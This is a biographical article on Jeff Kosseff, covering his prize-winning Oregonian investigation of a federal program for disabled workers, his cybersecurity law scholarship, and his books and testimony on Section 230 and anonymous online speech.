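# Jeff Kosseff: journalist, lawyer, cybersecurity law professor and writer on online speech and AI

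## Reporter, law clerk and media lawyer, 2001 to 2015

Jeff Kosseff is an American legal scholar and former newspaper reporter who holds the Silha chair in media ethics and law at the University of Minnesota. Journalists and members of Congress seek his views on online speech chiefly because he wrote a history of Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. His work for newspapers, first as a reporter and later as a lawyer, led him to the statute.

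### Section 230 and fault in defamation

The core of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is one 26-word sentence: "No provider or user of an interactive computer service shall be treated as the ..." The phrase "provider or user of an interactive computer service" is broad enough to cover an internet access company, a social network and a newspaper's comment page. The last six words limit the protection to material that came from somebody else.

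The word "publisher" matters because of defamation law, which lets people sue over false statements of fact that damage their reputations. A newspaper that prints a libellous letter can be liable along with its writer. If a reader posts the same libel under an article on the paper's website, the victim can sue the reader but generally not the paper. The paper remains liable for its own article, and it may delete the comment or leave it up. The law professor Eric Goldman (2020), in *How Section 230 Enhances the First Amendment*, calls Section 230 a "speech-enhancing" statute. The First Amendment, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech or of the press, sets a minimum level of protection, and Congress added to it with Section 230.

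The First Amendment also governs what a defamation plaintiff must prove about the defendant's state of mind. Until 1964, states could impose strict liability, so a publisher could be held liable for a damaging falsehood however careful it had been. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court ruled that a public official must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. It does not require spite. The Court soon extended the requirement to public figures.

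*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), brought by a Chicago lawyer whom a magazine had falsely called a communist, set an easier rule for private plaintiffs. States may let them win by proving less than public figures must, usually negligence, as long as the states do not return to strict liability. The Court reasoned that public figures can usually get a reply into the media and that most of them chose a life that invites scrutiny. A judge therefore has to decide whether the plaintiff is a public figure or a private person before anyone knows what the plaintiff must prove. The hard cases involve people who are generally unknown but prominent in one controversy.

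### The Oregonian

Kosseff earned a bachelor's degree and a master's in public policy at the University of Michigan. According to Kellogg (2020), in *Journalist-Turned-Cybersecurity Expert*, a profile for the District of Columbia Bar's magazine, he studied economics, wrote for the student paper and planned to become a business reporter. In 2001 he joined The Oregonian, the daily paper in Portland, to cover technology and telecommunications, and from 2004 to 2008 he worked in its Washington bureau. He covered the Oregon senator Ron Wyden day to day for about five years. Wyden had co-written Section 230 but never mentioned it, Kosseff told ProPublica in early 2021.

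Kosseff's prize-winning investigation began in late 2003, when the managing editor, Steve Engelberg, gave him a tax return filed by the Portland branch of the charity Goodwill Industries and asked why its chief executive earned more than half a million dollars. Tom Detzel, the paper's investigations editor, told the story in The IRE Journal (2006), the magazine of Investigative Reporters and Editors. Kosseff's reporting on Goodwill led to a 2005 story about an Oregon program that reserved public contracts for charities employing disabled people. Readers then urged him to look at the much larger federal version.

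The Javits-Wagner-O'Day program, later renamed AbilityOne, required federal agencies to buy certain goods and services from nonprofits where blind or severely disabled people did at least 75 percent of the labour. Its sales had doubled in a few years to $2.25 billion, largely because of military orders after the September 2001 attacks. A separate law let employers pay disabled workers less than the minimum wage if those workers produced less.

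Kosseff worked with Bryan Denson, an investigative reporter in Portland. Their first story, published in October 2005, found that more than 100 executives at the program's 50 most active nonprofits had six-figure pay packages, according to the summary in IRE's *CEO salaries soar at disabled workers’ expense* (2005). Les Zaitz, who had long experience with business and court records, joined them for the main series, which took ten months and ran on 5 and 6 March 2006. The reporters sent more than 100 Freedom of Information Act requests. The agency that ran the program had one part-time officer to answer them, so the paper agreed to narrow some and rank others. In return it got a database covering the finances and workforces of all 627 nonprofits, which Detzel considered the most important information to emerge. To examine pay, the reporters bought the tax returns of the 50 largest nonprofits,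 and Denson typed the figures into a separate database.

Braille Monitor's *JWOD Exposé Reveals Shocking Improprieties* (2006) reprinted both stories. The first showed that average pay and benefits for chief executives at the largest contractors rose 57 percent between 2000 and 2004, to $248,287, while hourly pay for their severely disabled workers rose 16 percent. Only about 18 percent of the program's money went to disabled workers' wages. Charities had also stretched the meaning of "severely disabled" to include back pain, substance abuse and, in some cases, nasal polyps or limited English. One mechanic with a corrected hearing problem and backaches earned $24.56 an hour, including benefits, repairing army vehicles. A woman with Down syndrome earned $3.91 an hour moving lumber for a charity that had tried for years to win a contract under the program.

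The most quoted number in the series, a median wage of $1.93 an hour, came from 1,644 workers at eight large charities, all paid below the minimum wage. It does not describe the program's 48,000 workers as a whole. The reporters also surveyed the 50 largest contractors to count the types of disability in the workforce, but only six answered, which the reporters told readers was too few to use.

The stories included the charities' defence that the army wanted working vehicles, and that a charity that hired only people with the most severe disabilities would lose the contract. Susan Fonfa, who ran a large New York charity, argued that mental illness and addiction can keep a person out of ordinary work as surely as a visible disability. The charities could not easily defend how they were policed. The government had handed regular inspections to two trade associations, which collected up to 4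 percent of each contract they monitored and so lost income whenever they expelled a member.

The second story was about the program's biggest contractor, the National Center for the Employment of the Disabled in El Paso, Texas, which had sold the government $834 million of goods in nine years, much of it chemical-warfare suits. Kosseff toured its factories with the photographer Faith Cathcart, who interpreted from Spanish, and interviewed a few workers he had picked at random. None said they were disabled. Documents provided stronger evidence than these few interviews. In a handwritten 2004 note, the charity's chief operating officer, Ernie Lopez, told its president, Robert E. Jones, that the disabled share of the workforce had fallen from 44 percent in 2002 to 38 percent. Jones had meanwhile signed annual reports that put it at 75 percent or more. From 1999 to 2004 the charity paid $14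 million to a management firm owned by his family trust.

Jones resigned the day the story appeared. Three days later the larger trade association recommended that the government bar the charity from the program, and said that people with true disabilities had performed less than 8 percent of its work. The Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, reported that by the end of the year the oversight committee had begun auditing other big contractors and a Senate committee was drafting an overhaul. Some of the scrutiny began before the Oregonian's story. Regulators had found labour problems in El Paso in 2005 and ordered a full review in January 2006, and the Senate had held a hearing on the program the previous October.

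The criminal case took five more years. Federal agents arrested Jones, Lopez and a board member in October 2008, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Texas (*Former National Center for the Employment of the Disabled Executives Indicted*, 2008). Jones pleaded guilty the following July. He admitted embezzling from the charity, bribing local officials and lying to the program's overseers about his workforce until 6 March 2006, the day the second story ran. In February 2011 a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to repay $68.4 million, according to KVIA's *Bob Jones, Former Head Of NCED, Sentenced To 10 Years In Prison*. ProPublica put the sum at $65 million and traced the federal inquiry to the newspaper's work in *Ex-Leader of Charity for Disabled Gets 10 Years in Prison*. Jurors acquitted Lopez of most charges but convicted him of conspiracy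 and making false statements, and he was sentenced to three years, the GSA Office of Inspector General reported.

Kosseff, Denson and Zaitz won the 2006 George Polk Award for National Reporting. Long Island University's *Past George Polk Award Winners* credits them with documenting a program that "enriched executives at the expense of taxpayers and underpaid workers". In 2007 they were finalists for the Pulitzer Prize in the same category. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* (2007) commends the Oregonian team for "stirring congressional action".

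### Clerkships and Covington & Burling

Kosseff gave up reporting after eight years, by Kellogg's count, and became a lawyer. According to University of Minnesota Law School's *Jeff Kosseff*, he earned his law degree at Georgetown University in Washington and clerked for federal judges Leonie Brinkema and Milan Smith. Law clerks are usually recent graduates who assist a judge for a year or two by reading the parties' briefs, researching disputed points, giving advice and often writing the first draft of an opinion.

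Brinkema's court, the federal district court for the Eastern District of Virginia, holds trials, so a clerk there deals with evidence and juries as well as questions of law. Smith's court, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, reviews the decisions of federal trial courts across the western states. Its rulings bind the federal trial courts in California, where many of the largest internet companies have their headquarters.

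He then practised at Covington & Burling, a large Washington law firm, where he represented media and technology companies. *Jeffrey Kosseff, CIPP/US*, a profile on the International Association of Privacy Professionals' site, describes his practice as privacy and cybersecurity law, while his Minnesota page describes it as First Amendment and cybersecurity law. His work covered all three fields, and he later taught and wrote about each of them.

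One of his assignments was to press for a federal shield law on behalf of a coalition of more than 70 media organisations. A shield law limits when courts or the government can force journalists to reveal their sources. Most states had one, but Congress had never passed one, and in 1972 the Supreme Court had held that the First Amendment does not excuse a reporter from testifying before a grand jury. While Kosseff was a newspaper reporter, Mark Fainaru-Wada and Lance Williams of the San Francisco Chronicle published leaked grand jury testimony about steroids in sport. A federal prosecutor asked their paper to name the leaker. The paper refused, but the reporters acknowledged that federal law gave them no protection.

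The campaign gained momentum in May 2013, when news broke that the Justice Department had secretly obtained telephone records of Associated Press journalists. Kosseff argued publicly that the affair showed why reporters needed a federal law. Opponents worried that such a law would hamper investigations into leaks of national secrets. It would also have to define who counted as a journalist, which was difficult when anybody could publish online. A Senate committee approved a bill that September, but the full Senate never voted on it.

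Kosseff came to Section 230 through routine work for companies with local news outlets, whose websites carried readers' comments. When people wrote in to demand that a comment be removed, he could reply with a one-page letter citing the statute, and the complaints "would magically go away", he told ProPublica. He was intrigued that the law let him "tell people to go buzz off". The ProPublica interviewer was a former managing editor of The Oregonian.

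### Two early articles

Kosseff (2010) first defended the statute in a law journal at the start of his legal career. The article, *Defending Section 230*, argued for intermediary immunity, which frees businesses that carry other people's speech from liability for it. After leaving practice, he returned to the theme in *The Value of Intermediary Immunity*, a paper for an Oxford conference. It describes a system in which online services may delete or edit what users post but have no legal duty to do so.

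He argued in the ProPublica interview that, without the statute, a site would have to either check every post before it appeared, which would upend the business of any large platform, or take down whatever drew a complaint. A review site such as Yelp depends on unfavourable reviews that the businesses would like removed. Complaints are easy to send, so if the site removed every review that drew one, many accurate reviews would disappear along with the false ones. If his own clients had been liable once they received notice, his one-page letters would not have been enough, and they would have had to investigate or delete the comment after each demand.

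The burden falls on people with a genuine claim. The person who wrote a libel may be anonymous or have no money, which makes the right to sue that person worth little. Kosseff has answered other critics of the statute by pointing out that the First Amendment protects much offensive or misleading speech whether or not Section 230 exists. That is a good reply to people who want to change the statute to rid the internet of lawful falsehoods, but a weaker one to victims of libel, because libel is already unlawful.

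His other early article, "Public or Private, Eliminating the Gertz Defamation Test", appeared in the University of Illinois's *Journal of Law, Technology & Policy* and called for an end to sorting plaintiffs into public figures and private people. Both of the Supreme Court's reasons for the distinction have weakened since 1974. A private person who could not answer a newspaper then can post a reply now, though perhaps to a much smaller audience. Someone who never sought attention can become notorious within hours when a stranger's post spreads.

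Much depends on what would replace the test. Requiring every plaintiff to prove actual malice would better protect speakers but make it much harder for ordinary people to clear their names. If negligence were enough for everyone, politicians could sue over honest mistakes, which *Sullivan* was meant to prevent. A court could also require actual malice whenever the statement concerned a public matter, whoever the plaintiff was.

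## Teaching and defining cybersecurity law at the Naval Academy, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 Kosseff left legal practice for the United States Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland, a four-year college that trains officers for the Navy and the Marine Corps. He was a civilian in its Cyber Science Department and taught cybersecurity law, the rules for protecting computer systems, networks and data. His students were undergraduates, few of whom would practise law. He stayed until 2026 and wrote most of his work on online speech there.

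The department's cyber operations major combines programming and networks with policy, law and ethics. An officer planning an operation against a foreign network has to know whether it will work and whether it is lawful. Kosseff wrote about this curriculum with Tracy Emmersen, Joseph Hatfield and Steven Orr in "The USNA's Interdisciplinary Approach to Cybersecurity Education", a 2019 article for the magazine *Computer*, according to the University of Minnesota Law School.

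The Sedona Conference's *Prof. Jeff Kosseff*, a biography from 2019 or later, lists him as an assistant professor. By 2022 he was an associate professor. His articles, such as *Defining Cybersecurity Law* (2018), carried a notice that the views in them were his alone and not those of the Academy, the Navy or the Defense Department. He worked for the Navy and wrote about foreign hacking and the American response to it, so readers might otherwise have taken his opinions for official policy.

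In the same note, Kosseff thanks Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency who also taught at the Academy. He and Inglis had published a defence of Section 702 in 2016. That law lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants.

### The textbook

Kosseff wrote a textbook, *Cybersecurity Law*, for the kind of student he taught. Wiley published the first edition in 2017 for courses in computer science, cyber operations and information technology management as well as law. It was also meant as a reference for lawyers, managers and insurers. Its ten chapters cover data security, hacking, surveillance, privacy and international law, and an appendix summarises each state's rules on telling people about a data breach.

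New law soon made each edition out of date. The second edition of *Cybersecurity Law* (Kosseff, 2019) added coverage of recent settlements between companies and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. It also added rules for the financial sector and the law of war as it applies to cyberspace. Wiley marketed the 2022 edition as a full update and pitched it to lawyers who had clients to protect.

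By then the Supreme Court had decided *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), its first case on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Lower courts had disagreed for years about whether people break that law when they misuse information they are allowed to see. The Court held that they do not. A police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database.

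The fourth edition of Kosseff's *Cybersecurity Law* (2025) describes how lower courts have applied that ruling. It also covers the 2023 federal cybersecurity rules for publicly traded companies, a law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report serious attacks, and "geofence" warrants, which police use to seek data on every phone that was near a crime. Wiley released the 928-page hardback in October 2025, but Kosseff dated the foreword 2026, so both years appear in catalogues.

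### What is cybersecurity law?

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 as 136 pages of a 2,009-page spending bill. The Act uses the word "cybersecurity" nearly 200 times without defining it. Kosseff thought this was typical of policymakers, who often meant different things by the word. Before offering a definition, he looked at the harm one attack had caused.

In 2014 hackers emailed executives at Sony Pictures a link to a fake Apple page. Some executives typed in their passwords, which the hackers used to work out their logins for the studio's network. The hackers copied emails and unreleased films, then ran software that wiped nearly half of the company's 6,797 personal computers and more than half of its 1,555 servers. Sony went back to fax machines and paid its 7,000 employees with paper cheques. The American government blamed North Korea, whose leader is the target of an assassination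 plot in *The Interview*, a film Sony was about to release. When the hackers threatened violence at screenings, Sony cancelled the initial release. A law about personal data could deal with the leaked employee records, but had little bearing on the wiped servers or the cancelled film.

Kosseff therefore asked what such a law should secure, whose systems it should cover, how and when it should protect them, and why. He answered the first question with three standard goals from security engineering: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see information, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it is there when needed. In 2016 attackers flooded the servers of Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, and made Netflix and Twitter unreachable for most of a day. A law that covered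 only stolen data would not have applied to this attack on availability, or to one that disabled thousands of pacemakers.

The law also has to cover both government and private systems, because the government depends on private networks.

Kosseff argued that cybersecurity law should combine penalties with incentives. A 2011 breach of Sony's PlayStation network cost the company $171 million, yet Sony still did not properly protect its film studio before a later breach. Kosseff acknowledged that one company proves little, but he also cited Benjamin Dean of Columbia University, who found that the breaches at Sony, Target and Home Depot each cost less than 1 percent of annual revenue. Fines large enough to frighten such companies might ruin a careful company hit by a new kind of attack.

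He saw more room for cooperation in cybersecurity law than in environmental law, because chief executives don't want their companies hacked, while a carmaker may well save money by polluting. This is the weakest step in the argument, because if a breach costs a company less than 1 percent of its revenue, much of the damage falls on its customers, and harm to outsiders is also the usual reason for regulating pollution.

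He wanted laws that would prevent attacks, speed recovery and use punishment to deter future attacks. They were meant to protect individuals, the economy and national security. In his view, harm to individuals included more than financial loss. After hackers published the names of customers of Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, some resigned from their jobs and a few killed themselves. He developed the point in a separate article, *Cybersecurity of the Person* (2018), which argues that American cybersecurity law grew out of worries about identity theft and still focuses too narrowly on financial harm.

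Under the resulting definition, cybersecurity law uses "forward-looking regulations and incentives" to promote the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of government and private information, systems and networks. Its goal is to protect individual rights and privacy, economic interests and national security.

Kosseff's definition describes what the law ought to achieve, which gives legislators a standard for judging existing laws. It is less useful for deciding which laws belong to the field, since a badly written hacking statute that made computers less safe would still be cybersecurity law in the ordinary sense. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, instead listed the field's subjects, including the special rules for government attacks on networks, while granting that any such list is a matter of perspective. Goldfoot (2023), in *Cybersecurity as a Legal Problem*, started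 from the field's "many silos". Lawyers think of the anti-hacking statutes if a hacker takes a teenager's private photo from an online account, but of the constitutional limits on searches if the government wants the same photo. A list of subjects or silos shows students where to look. Eicks (2018), in *Cybersecurity Law*, made Kosseff's article the first reading for her course at Vermont Law School.

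### Where existing law fell short

Kosseff then compared six bodies of law with the definition. Most protected the confidentiality of personal information and punished companies after something had gone wrong.

Breach-notification laws were his clearest example. Forty-eight states and the District of Columbia had one, and their requirements conflicted. Many states required a company to explain how the breach happened, while Massachusetts prohibited this. Companies had to sort out these differences when they should have been repairing their systems. Kosseff found little evidence that the notices deterred anyone. In a survey by the research organisation RAND, more than a quarter of American adults had received a notice in the previous year, and nearly 90 percent of them had kept doing business with the company. Manufacturers did not have to report attacks that knocked their internet-connected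 cameras offline.

Private lawsuits had a similar focus on stolen data, and courts disagreed about whether people could sue before a thief had misused it. Surveillance law protected privacy but could make it harder for companies to share warnings with the government. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was better, because its definition of damage covers integrity and availability as well. But many attackers worked from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, beyond the reach of American courts. The Cybersecurity Act came closest to what Kosseff wanted. It let companies monitor their networks and share information about threats, with some protection from lawsuits. Privacy advocates objected that the protection could also cover companies that mishandled personal data. He thought their concern was well founded but the safeguards were fairly strong.

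He sketched a data security law with two tiers to show how penalties and rewards might fit together. The first tier would require basic measures, such as encrypting health and financial data, and companies that ignored them and then suffered a breach would face fines or lawsuits. The second would be voluntary and much stricter. A company that passed a yearly independent audit could earn a tax credit or limited immunity from lawsuits.

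If Congress had enacted the sketch, its compulsory tier would have required, among other things, password changes every 90 days. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes much of the federal government's technical guidance, had recently abandoned that practice. In 2017 it advised against routine password changes because people tend to respond with weak and predictable variations.

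### Seven principles and ten improvements

Kosseff addressed this problem of keeping up in his next article, *Hacking Cybersecurity Law* (2019), which the University of Illinois Law Review published in 2020. It sets out seven principles for radically reshaping the law. He argued that legislators should be informed about the technology, and he wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which had closed in 1995. Rules should be clear to the companies that must follow them and adaptable, if necessary by letting an agency update them. They should also be comprehensive enough to cover ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. State rules should be consistent with one another, countries should coordinate theirs, and federal agencies should collaborate with one another and with business.

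It is hard to make a cybersecurity law both clear and adaptable. A company can easily tell whether it has obeyed an order to change passwords every 90 days, but the order may become bad advice. A duty to take "reasonable" care lasts longer but gives engineers much less guidance. Letting an agency write and revise detailed rules is a sensible compromise, provided that Congress gives it the authority and the agency keeps the rules current.

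By 2023 Kosseff was more hopeful. In "Upgrading Cybersecurity Law", in the Houston Law Review, he identified ten recent developments that followed his principles. One was the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan group that included members of Congress, officials and outside experts. The commission held more than 300 meetings. Its March 2020 report made over 75 recommendations, and Congress drew on 25 of them in its next annual defence act.

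One of them was a National Cyber Director to advise the president and coordinate the many agencies involved. Kosseff had proposed a similar office in his previous article, modelled on the Director of National Intelligence. Inglis, his former colleague, was the first to hold the job. Kosseff also praised a 2022 law under which the federal government offers state and local governments training and technical help that they can refuse. These examples show that Congress had moved in the direction he favoured, but not whether the new laws reduced the number of successful attacks.

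### From a legal duty to a software requirement

The FTC polices data security under a law that bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices and does not mention computers. For years its orders told companies to adopt a "reasonable" security program. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused to enforce such an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, and the agency had to become more specific. *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, a Columbia Law Review article, recounts that the judges objected to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

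Kosseff saw that the new orders might be useful to programmers. In *How FTC Data Security Cases Inform the Development of Legally Accountable Software* (Kosseff, Fenske and colleagues, 2025), he and three computer scientists analysed eighteen cases brought after the LabMD ruling. They found that the FTC now matched the terms of each order to the failures alleged in its complaint, and they drew six lessons for people who build or use software. One is to encrypt stored data.

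The FTC cites its case against CafePress, an online shop for customised goods, as an example of that duty. CafePress had stored customers' Social Security numbers unencrypted, and a hacker copied more than 180,000 of them. The statute treats a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. A stolen number exposes its owner to identity fraud, customers could not inspect the shop's database, and encryption is cheap. The FTC's order required the company to encrypt the numbers.

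For a developer, this becomes a testable requirement that the program encrypt a Social Security number before writing it to disk and store the key elsewhere. A thief who copies the database then gets only scrambled text.

Encryption does not help if the thief logs in as an employee, since the program will decrypt the record for him. Two of the other lessons address this. Software should give employees access only to what their jobs require, so that a thief with a warehouse worker's login can't open payroll records. It should also record and flag unusual activity, such as one account opening thousands of records overnight. Kosseff and colleagues also recommend using layers of protection and focusing more on people and procedures than on particular products.

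An FTC settlement binds only the company that signs it, so other companies have to infer what the agency would expect of them. An order tailored to one company's mistakes may give less guidance to a company with different ones. It helps to read many orders together, as DFRLab (2024), a group at the Atlantic Council think tank, did with 47 FTC cases. It concluded that their standards offer a foundation for rules on software makers' liability.

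### Cyber operations and international law

Kosseff also wrote a series of papers for CyCon, an annual conference on cyber conflict held in Estonia, about what a country may do when another hacks it. International law allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, but most experts did not think that wiping Sony's computers amounted to one. His 2019 paper examined "defend forward", the American policy of disrupting hackers at their source, which can mean entering networks abroad. In 2020 he wrote about retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful response such as expelling diplomats. A 2024 paper, listed by University of Minnesota Law School, covered "hunt forward" missions, in which an ally invites American teams to search its networks for intruders. The invitation makes these missions much easier to justify than entering without one. The paper also argued for collective countermeasures, which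 would let one country help another by taking steps against the attacker that would normally be unlawful. Governments disagree about this idea, which Estonia endorsed and France rejected in 2019. In 2026 he and Hatfield wrote about artificial intelligence and neutrality in war.

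## Books on online speech, 2019 to 2026

Kosseff published three books about online speech while he taught at the Academy, and a fourth in the year he left. He began the first, *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*, in 2016, when few people outside technology law had heard of Section 230. The book came out in 2019. By July 2020, when he explained the statute to a Senate subcommittee, President Trump and his likely opponent, Joe Biden, had both called for its repeal.

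### A history of Section 230

*The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* covers the origins and effects of Section 230. Kosseff credits the statute, more than any other law, with the open internet, because it let sites such as Yelp, Wikipedia and Facebook build their businesses on what their users wrote. Publishers Weekly found the argument convincing in its review.

The history begins with a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for selling obscene books, whether or not they knew what was in them. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed a shop owner's conviction. The Constitution did not protect obscenity, but a strictly liable bookseller would tend to stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books along with the obscene ones. Kosseff (2020), in *Testimony of Jeff Kosseff*, told the senators that the Court never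 specified how much a bookseller had to know. Lower courts settled on a rule that a distributor is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, of the illegal content. This rule did not protect publishers such as newspapers.

In the 1990s judges had to decide which rule applied to online services. CompuServe, an early dial-up service, carried another company's newsletter, which allegedly libelled someone. In 1991 a federal judge compared CompuServe to a library and dismissed the case, because nobody had shown that it knew or should have known about the libel. Its rival Prodigy marketed itself to families and had conduct rules and paid moderators. When a user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a Prodigy message board, the firm sued, and in May 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy's control over its boards made it a publisher. A service that tried to remove offensive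 posts was therefore in a worse legal position than one that left them alone. Kosseff thinks the judge got the law wrong, because every distributor has some control over what it carries, just as a bookshop can refuse to sell a book.

Three weeks later the Senate voted to make it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Wyden, then a Democratic congressman, and his Republican colleague Chris Cox offered an alternative that would protect online services from liability and encourage them to screen content themselves. The House approved it by 420 votes to 4 after a debate that fills less than four pages of the Congressional Record. Negotiators then put both measures into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions the next year but left Section 230, which nobody had challenged, in place.

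The negotiators also made small but important edits to the Cox-Wyden text, as Kosseff (2023) shows in *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?*. The original protected services from liability for information from "an" information content provider. The final version changed "an" to "another", which makes clear that a service gets no protection for its own material. The negotiators also deleted a ban on federal regulation of internet content, which had been one of the bill's main selling points, and added a sentence blocking lawsuits under inconsistent state laws. They left almost no record of why they made these changes.

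Judges could still read the 26 words as making an online service liable, like a bookshop, once it knew about a libel, or as ruling out liability for users' posts altogether. A federal appeals court took up the question in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). An anonymous user had posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and given Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Angry strangers flooded him with calls, and he sued America Online for failing to deal with the posts promptly. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson ruled that a distributor's liability is one kind of publisher's liability, so the statute barred both. Like Kosseff later, he worried that services would otherwise delete whatever drew a complaint. Other courts adopted his reading, so a platform can leave up a post it knows about without becoming liable for it.

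Many critics of the statute object to *Zeran*. Brookings' *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* argues that the courts overlooked uncertainty in the legislative record. Goldberg (2024), a lawyer who represents victims of online abuse, told a House subcommittee that judges now use a "throwaway line" from the case to dismiss claims about far more powerful technology. Franks (2024), a law professor, emphasised in her testimony that Congress wanted to encourage services to remove harmful material. Under *Zeran*, a site that removes nothing gets the same protection from suits over its users' posts.

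Kosseff concedes that another judge could have read the statute more narrowly. He supports the broad reading by citing Cox and Wyden, who told him they agreed with Wilkinson, and a 2002 House committee report that endorsed *Zeran*. Both came after the vote, so they are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1996, and Kosseff doubts that most members knew or understood what they were passing. By 2023 he had concluded that the statute's purpose changed as its text did, though he found that every version aimed to let platforms moderate as they saw fit and to help online speech and business grow.

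### Must a platform be neutral?

A platform does not lose its Section 230 protection by favouring some opinions over others. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Kosseff called the common belief that it does a "persistent myth". Congress passed the statute partly to undo a ruling that had penalised Prodigy for moderating. Kosseff told senators that he had met "far too many lawyers" who advised websites not to moderate for fear of losing Section 230 protection, and he worried that some sites had left up harmful posts as a result.

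Congress could add a neutrality rule, but Kosseff doubted that anyone could say what it would require. Platforms remove a lot of lawful material, including pornography, bullying and encouragement of anorexia, and a strictly neutral site would have to keep it. Limiting the rule to politics would not help much, because some political arguments border on hate speech. He granted that the market had changed since 1996, when few people's livelihoods depended on a Prodigy account. By 2020, suspension from a large social network could do real damage. He thought Congress should consider whether competition for users was still enough to keep platforms' rules acceptable.

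He also gave the senators an example of people blaming Section 230 for speech that the First Amendment protects. In August 2019 the New York Times printed the 26 words under a headline about online hate speech, with the line "Because this law shields it". The paper ran a correction, but a federal judge cited the article later that month.

### Victims and reform

The hardest cases for Kosseff's position involve conduct that is already unlawful. He described one of them, *Herrick v. Grindr*, to the senators. Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app and claimed that Herrick wanted to act out rape fantasies. About 1,100 men responded, and many went to Herrick's home and workplace demanding sex and drugs. Herrick contacted Grindr about 100 times and got only an automated reply. The courts dismissed his lawsuit against Grindr because of Section 230. Kosseff acknowledged that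 fear of retaliation may keep victims from suing the person responsible.

In *How to Fix Section 230* (2023), law professor Danielle Citron makes the fullest case that the statute leaves such people without a remedy. She relies on Kosseff's book for the history and calls it "indispensable", but rejects his warning that large cuts to the immunity could destroy online free speech. She argues that the abuse also silences people, most often women and minorities, who withdraw from the internet and struggle to keep jobs. Meanwhile, sites that solicit intimate pictures without the subject's consent earn money from advertising and bear none of the harm.

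She would preserve platforms' freedom to remove posts. Sites that deliberately solicit, encourage or leave up stalking, harassment or intimate privacy violations would lose their immunity for users' posts. Other platforms would keep their immunity in cases of such abuse only if they had taken reasonable steps against it. Congress would list the steps, such as a system for reporting violations, and an agency could add details.

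Kosseff's article on the purpose of Section 230 was an invited reply to Citron. He called her plan the most nuanced he had seen and preferred it to a 2017 version she had co-written, which did not define the steps platforms would have to take. He worried most that regulators with ties to large technology companies might write rules that only those companies could afford to follow. He was tempted to exempt small platforms, but Citron had shown that some small sites behave very badly. Putting the details in the statute would limit the regulators' power but make the rules harder to update, a problem he had also met in cybersecurity law. He finished the article "not convinced" that Section 230 needed to change.

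This reply addresses the side effects of Citron's plan but does not give someone in Herrick's position another way to make an app act. Kosseff came closest to that in 2020, when he praised parts of the Platform Accountability and Consumer Transparency (PACT) Act, a bill by the Republican senator John Thune and the Democrat Brian Schatz. According to the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The PACT Act and Section 230* (2023), a platform would have lost its protection for content once it received a court order finding that content unlawful. Kosseff said the worst-hit victims of defamation usually want the material removed more than they want money, but he warned that people might forge court orders. A victim would also have to win a case first, and an order about one fake profile might not cover the next.

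The bill also required platforms to publish their moderation rules and report what they removed. Kosseff supported greater transparency, by law if necessary, and proposed a commission of victims' advocates, civil liberties groups, police and technology companies to gather facts before Congress acted. He declined to endorse any particular change to Section 230. He was wary of repeal because nobody knew how platforms would react. As a warning, he pointed to 2018, when Congress amended the law to remove protection for certain sex-trafficking claims and the classified advertising site Craigslist then closed its entire personals section.

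Repeal of Section 230 still lacked broad support in March 2026. Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026) reports that senators from both parties criticised the statute at a hearing but mostly stopped short of backing full repeal. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, where Kosseff once clerked, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from lawsuits. A platform can still win under that rule, but it may have to spend more time and money in court first. In *Section 230*, their collected posts on the news site Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon attack the ruling for removing the statute's main benefit, the early dismissal of bad cases. Kosseff had told senators in 2020 that early dismissal spared both sides extensive discovery, the stage when they must hand over evidence.

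### Anonymous speech

If victims can't sue the platform, they have to find the person who wrote the post. Kosseff's second book, *The United States of Anonymous* (2022), is about how far the law should protect that person's identity. He had written about online anonymity in 2015, and in 2019 he won an Andrew Carnegie Fellowship, which supports scholars' research and writing. The Carnegie Corporation lists his project as "United States of Anonymous Speech".

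The book traces an American tradition of anonymous writing that is older than the Constitution, whose supporters argued for it in newspapers under the name Publius. People who criticise the powerful may lose their jobs or face violence if they have to sign their names. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists. In 1995 it ruled for Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax.

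State courts later adapted these principles to the internet. Companies had begun suing unnamed critics and then demanding that websites or internet providers identify them. A New Jersey court set out a test in 2001 that requires a plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous writer, identify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the writer's right to remain anonymous. This prevents a company with a weak case from using a lawsuit merely to find out who has been complaining about it, but still lets a person with good evidence of libel get a name.

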